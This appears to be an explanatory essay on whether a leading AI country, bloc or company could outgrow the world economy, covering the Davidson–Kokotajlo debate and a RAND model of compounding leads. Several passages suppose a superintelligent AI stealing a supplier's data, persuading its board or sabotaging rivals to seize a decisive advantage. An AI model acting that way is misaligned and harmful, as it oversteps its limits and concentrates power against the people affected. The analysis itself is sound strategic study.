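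He also thought the loss would be bearable if growth was fast. A country that lost two thirds of its production would recover in 19 months if production doubled every year, and in 11 days if it doubled every week. But countries may not lose equal shares. If a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production while the others lost half of theirs, its share would fall back to 50%.

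#### Diffusion and the incentive to sell

Davidson found the objection that technology diffuses the most convincing. A leader has to discover new technology, while its followers can copy it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. To prevent copying, the leader's government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. When an American firm sells a new machine to a German one, both firms benefit, but Germany also learns how to make the machine. Neither firm has a reason to take that into account, although it reduces America's future share of the world economy.

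Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI shows German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots build the next generation in Germany. The German government can tax the output even if American companies own it. Kokotajlo was not reassured, because Europeans built factories, mines and railways in their colonies, often through peaceful trade, and still ended up dominating those colonies.

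Outgrowing the world also sets a precedent. If 100 people each control 1% of output, 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thought that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would face less of this risk because its government could stop a breakaway.

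He tentatively concluded that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thought this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extended today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, though a small group that had seized power might also attempt it. He was unsure whether diffusion would keep the United States, or a bloc it led, below 90% of world output.

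An economic lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so capturing all of the sun's output would increase the energy supply by a factor of more than a billion, or about 30 doublings. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its economic output, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of those resources. It would gain a larger share only if an early start let it take nearly everything, and Davidson left open whether that would happen.

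Winter-Levy, who had argued that a second-strike capability protects a weaker country, told Davidson that none of this amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States cannot dominate Russia. He argued that economic size used to determine how well a country could defend itself, but that nuclear weapons changed this. Davidson agreed that the essay should have addressed the point. But he thought that such a large economic lead would also bring a large technological lead, which would probably let the leader remove its rivals' second-strike capability at some point. Another reader argued that a nuclear attack would hardly matter to a country that had grown to 70% to 99% of world output, because most of its industry would be in space.

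### The millionfold gap and the Israel example

Davidson's essay starts from shares of the present economy, but Kokotajlo thought those shares would hardly matter in a fast enough takeoff. For a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, which they were discussing, Davidson estimated that a six-month lead would multiply the leader's effective compute by about a million. By the share formula, an actor with only a millionth of the world's computing power could then match everyone else.

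That would be true only of effective compute. Kokotajlo estimated from the same scenario that a project six months behind would get about a hundredth of the leader's research speedup. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings instead of 20, and it lets an actor match the rest of the world only if it starts with at least 1% of the total. Neither number measures the leader's stock of steel or robots.

Kokotajlo claimed that with a six-month lead in such a takeoff, China or perhaps even Israel could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. His first scenario gave Israel 5% of the world's computing power and the United States more than ten times as much, but he withdrew it because the United States would catch up quickly. He then assumed that Israel had superintelligence and the United States was six months from getting it, a scenario he called unlikely.

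In his account, Israel would sell software, drugs, films and consulting abroad and spend the income on minerals and other materials. It would convert its factories to build cheap, effective robots. By the time the United States had superintelligence and was converting its first factories, Israel's would already be highly advanced and making robots and weapons in large quantities.

Davidson agreed that Israel would win if it owned more than half of the world's physical capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) within six months of the end of the software feedback loop. After that, followers would have roughly equal AI and a larger industrial base to use it on. He doubted that physical capital would double in less than three months so soon after the software improvements slowed.

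A doubling time of three months would be much too long for Israel. Israel produces about 0.5% of world output, and if its share of physical capital is similar, its capital has to grow about 200-fold relative to everyone else's to reach half of the world's total. This takes 7.6 doublings, or one every 24 days for six months. At one doubling every three months, Israel would need a lead of 23 months. A country would have to start with 20% of the world's physical capital to reach half in six months at that pace, so Davidson's condition is roughly right for China but far too lenient for Israel.

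Kokotajlo replied that he expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so Israel would have begun building before its software stopped improving. He also expected a leader who knew that a rival was six months behind to act, for example by using new weapons or political manoeuvres to delay the rival. But even if Israel tripled its lead to 18 months, it would still have to double its physical capital every 2.4 months, far faster than the one-year doubling that Davidson and others have estimated for a fully automated economy.

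#### A company on its own

Davidson asked whether Kokotajlo's Israel example assumed that the government and the AI company had merged. If they had not, the company would trade with a few Israeli firms and many more foreign ones, and Israel would outgrow the world only if the company alone outgrew it. Kokotajlo had imagined close cooperation with the government, but thought a company might manage alone. It could sell products for cash, buy materials and labour, and build a robot economy that no longer needed either, at which point its money would hardly matter.

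Davidson had considered a similar case in the Forethought essay. A company gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by buying up most of the computing power or by sabotaging its rivals. It then acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine more months before anyone catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double about once a month to match that in time.

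He chose the deadline because manufacturers learn to make better machines partly by making a lot of them. If the rest of the world gets equally good AI while it still has more physical capital than the company, it will produce more in its next doubling than the company has ever produced. It will learn more from doing so, and then grow faster as well as being larger. The company therefore has to overtake the others in physical capital before their AI is equally good.

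In the discussion, Davidson accepted several points in the company's favour. A more intelligent AI might learn more from each machine it builds. The company would also go through many generations of machines, using the lessons of each to improve the next, while the rest of the world built one very large generation. The doubling time might also shorten over time. A reader calculated that growth could begin at one doubling every 2.4 months if the pace doubled with every three doublings of capital.

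Davidson later thought that the most plausible version had a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital and doublings that took a month at first and then got shorter. To match what everyone else owned, the company would need to grow 1,600-fold, or 10.6 doublings. These would fit into six months if each doubling took about 13% less time than the last. If doublings kept taking a month, the company would finish with $16 trillion, or 4% of what everyone else owned. He still expected the company to fail on economic grounds, but thought success more plausible than he had in the essay.

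Much faster doublings would need a different kind of technology. Kokotajlo thought there was a chance of between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AI systems could design and build tiny self-replicating machines in under three months, by running experiments in thousands of rented laboratories. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%. Another reader doubted that the company needed half of the world's physical capital, because a very large supply of skilled labour would let it use less capital more productively.

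### The leverage of suppliers

To grow this fast, a company needs help from firms that already know how to make things. Davidson's main example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. If the AI leader helped ASML design a better machine, the two would have to divide the profit. ASML has no serious competitor and could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Other suppliers might have similar bargaining power, especially in chip-making, and together they could take enough of the gains to stop the leader from outgrowing everyone.

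Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would find a way around an uncooperative supplier. It could steal ASML's data, buy the company, hire away its staff or persuade its board. It could also pay ASML's suppliers to work for the leader and build the machines itself in less than six months. He pointed out that ASML was close to the best case for Davidson's argument, because robots, raw materials and ordinary manufactured goods come from far more companies, which would find it harder to act together.

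Davidson replied that such companies keep their most valuable knowledge on computers with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. ASML had built its factories over many years with its suppliers' output, and he expected the leader to need many months to replace them even if it worked far more efficiently. A leader that spent three months of a six-month lead replacing ASML would have only three left to use the new machines.

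The length of the lead therefore affects ASML's bargaining position as well as the leader's. ASML can refuse a bad offer because it expects a second customer soon. If the leader could keep everyone else from building superintelligence for years, ASML would have nobody else to sell to. Davidson considered this the strongest argument on Kokotajlo's side. By this argument, the leader's ability to sabotage its rivals matters more than the speed of its own growth.

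### RAND's decisive economic advantage

The arguments so far concern how far a leader can get before the others catch up, whereas Sytsma modelled whether they would catch up at all. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which economic feedback keeps widening an initial lead, so that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. He does not claim that the leader could then force anyone to obey it.

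His model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, deployment and hardware. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 1 means that the leader is 2.7 times as far along. While hardware is plentiful and once the initial head start has faded, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change each year as follows:

change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

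The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the follower tends to catch up, and a value of −0.14 halves the gap in about five years. β measures how strongly wider deployment improves the leader's technology, for example by generating data, and ρ measures how strongly better technology increases deployment. If hardware is scarce, deployment can grow no faster than hardware, and the income gap widens the hardware gap at a rate μ.

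Sytsma describes three ways a lead can compound. The last column gives the number of simulations in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Feedback | Condition for a widening gap | Simulations reaching 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI speeds up AI research | λx > 0 | 1,942 |
| Income pays for hardware, which improves AI | β × μ > λx × (λh + μ) | 80 |
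| Deployment improves AI, which increases deployment | β × ρ > λx × λz | 2 |

(λh is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself. The conditions in the second and third rows apply when λx is negative, and the second also assumes that investment responds quickly to income.)

The third condition is easy to meet in theory. If both gaps would halve every three and a half years without feedback, λx and λz are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04, so values of β and ρ just above 0.2 meet the condition. Only two simulations reached 100-fold in this way because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware.

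A hardware shortage can also turn a widening gap into one that closes very slowly. In an example that Sytsma calls a stable gap, every λ is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the third condition holds (0.08 against 0.0225) and the gap would widen. With scarce hardware, the second condition fails (0.01 against 0.015), so the gap closes and the lead is not decisive by his definition, but by the model's equations the gap takes about 30 years to halve.

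#### The length of the head start

None of the three conditions includes the lead time. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and the share in which the gap closed stayed between 20% and 24%. Longer head starts did make a 100-fold gap more common. With quick investment, 46% of simulations reached that gap after a three-month head start, 53% after six months and 62% after 24. With slow investment, the figures were 39%, 45% and 58%.

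Making the head start eight times as long raised the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points. The head starts are also small by the standards of the takeoff debate. Before feedback sets in, a six-month head start can put the leader's technology ahead by a factor of at most about 1.65, while Davidson discussed a millionfold gap. If the feedback is strong enough, almost any head start will grow.

Reaching the 100-fold mark takes 6.6 doublings and would let a bloc with 1% of the world's population match the output of everyone else. In a shorter account of the work, Sytsma gives a median time to reach it of about ten years when AI speeds up its own research, though some simulations took only three, and about 14.5 years when the other feedbacks drive the growth. Kokotajlo imagined a much faster contest that would be over in months.

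These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the simulations began with AI that speeds up its own research enough to widen the gap. It is therefore unsurprising that this feedback accounts for 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Only about 5% of the other roughly 1,500 simulations reached a 100-fold gap.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma took it from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automating AI research might make software progress three to six times as fast. He assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, so the leader's advantage widens by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies this number by the existing gap, which makes large gaps grow much faster than the original estimate implies. A leader with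 a gap of 4, for example, gains 2 a year instead of 0.5.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that there are only two blocs, with no allies or neutral countries to help the follower. It tracks income, and a country whose people are 100 times as rich as its rival's could still face that rival's nuclear weapons.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on how fast the leader could add hardware. It kept the gap below 100-fold for all 20 years in 93% of cases where AI did not speed up its own research, but in only 12% of cases where it did. When the follower acted much earlier, the 12% rose to about 25%.
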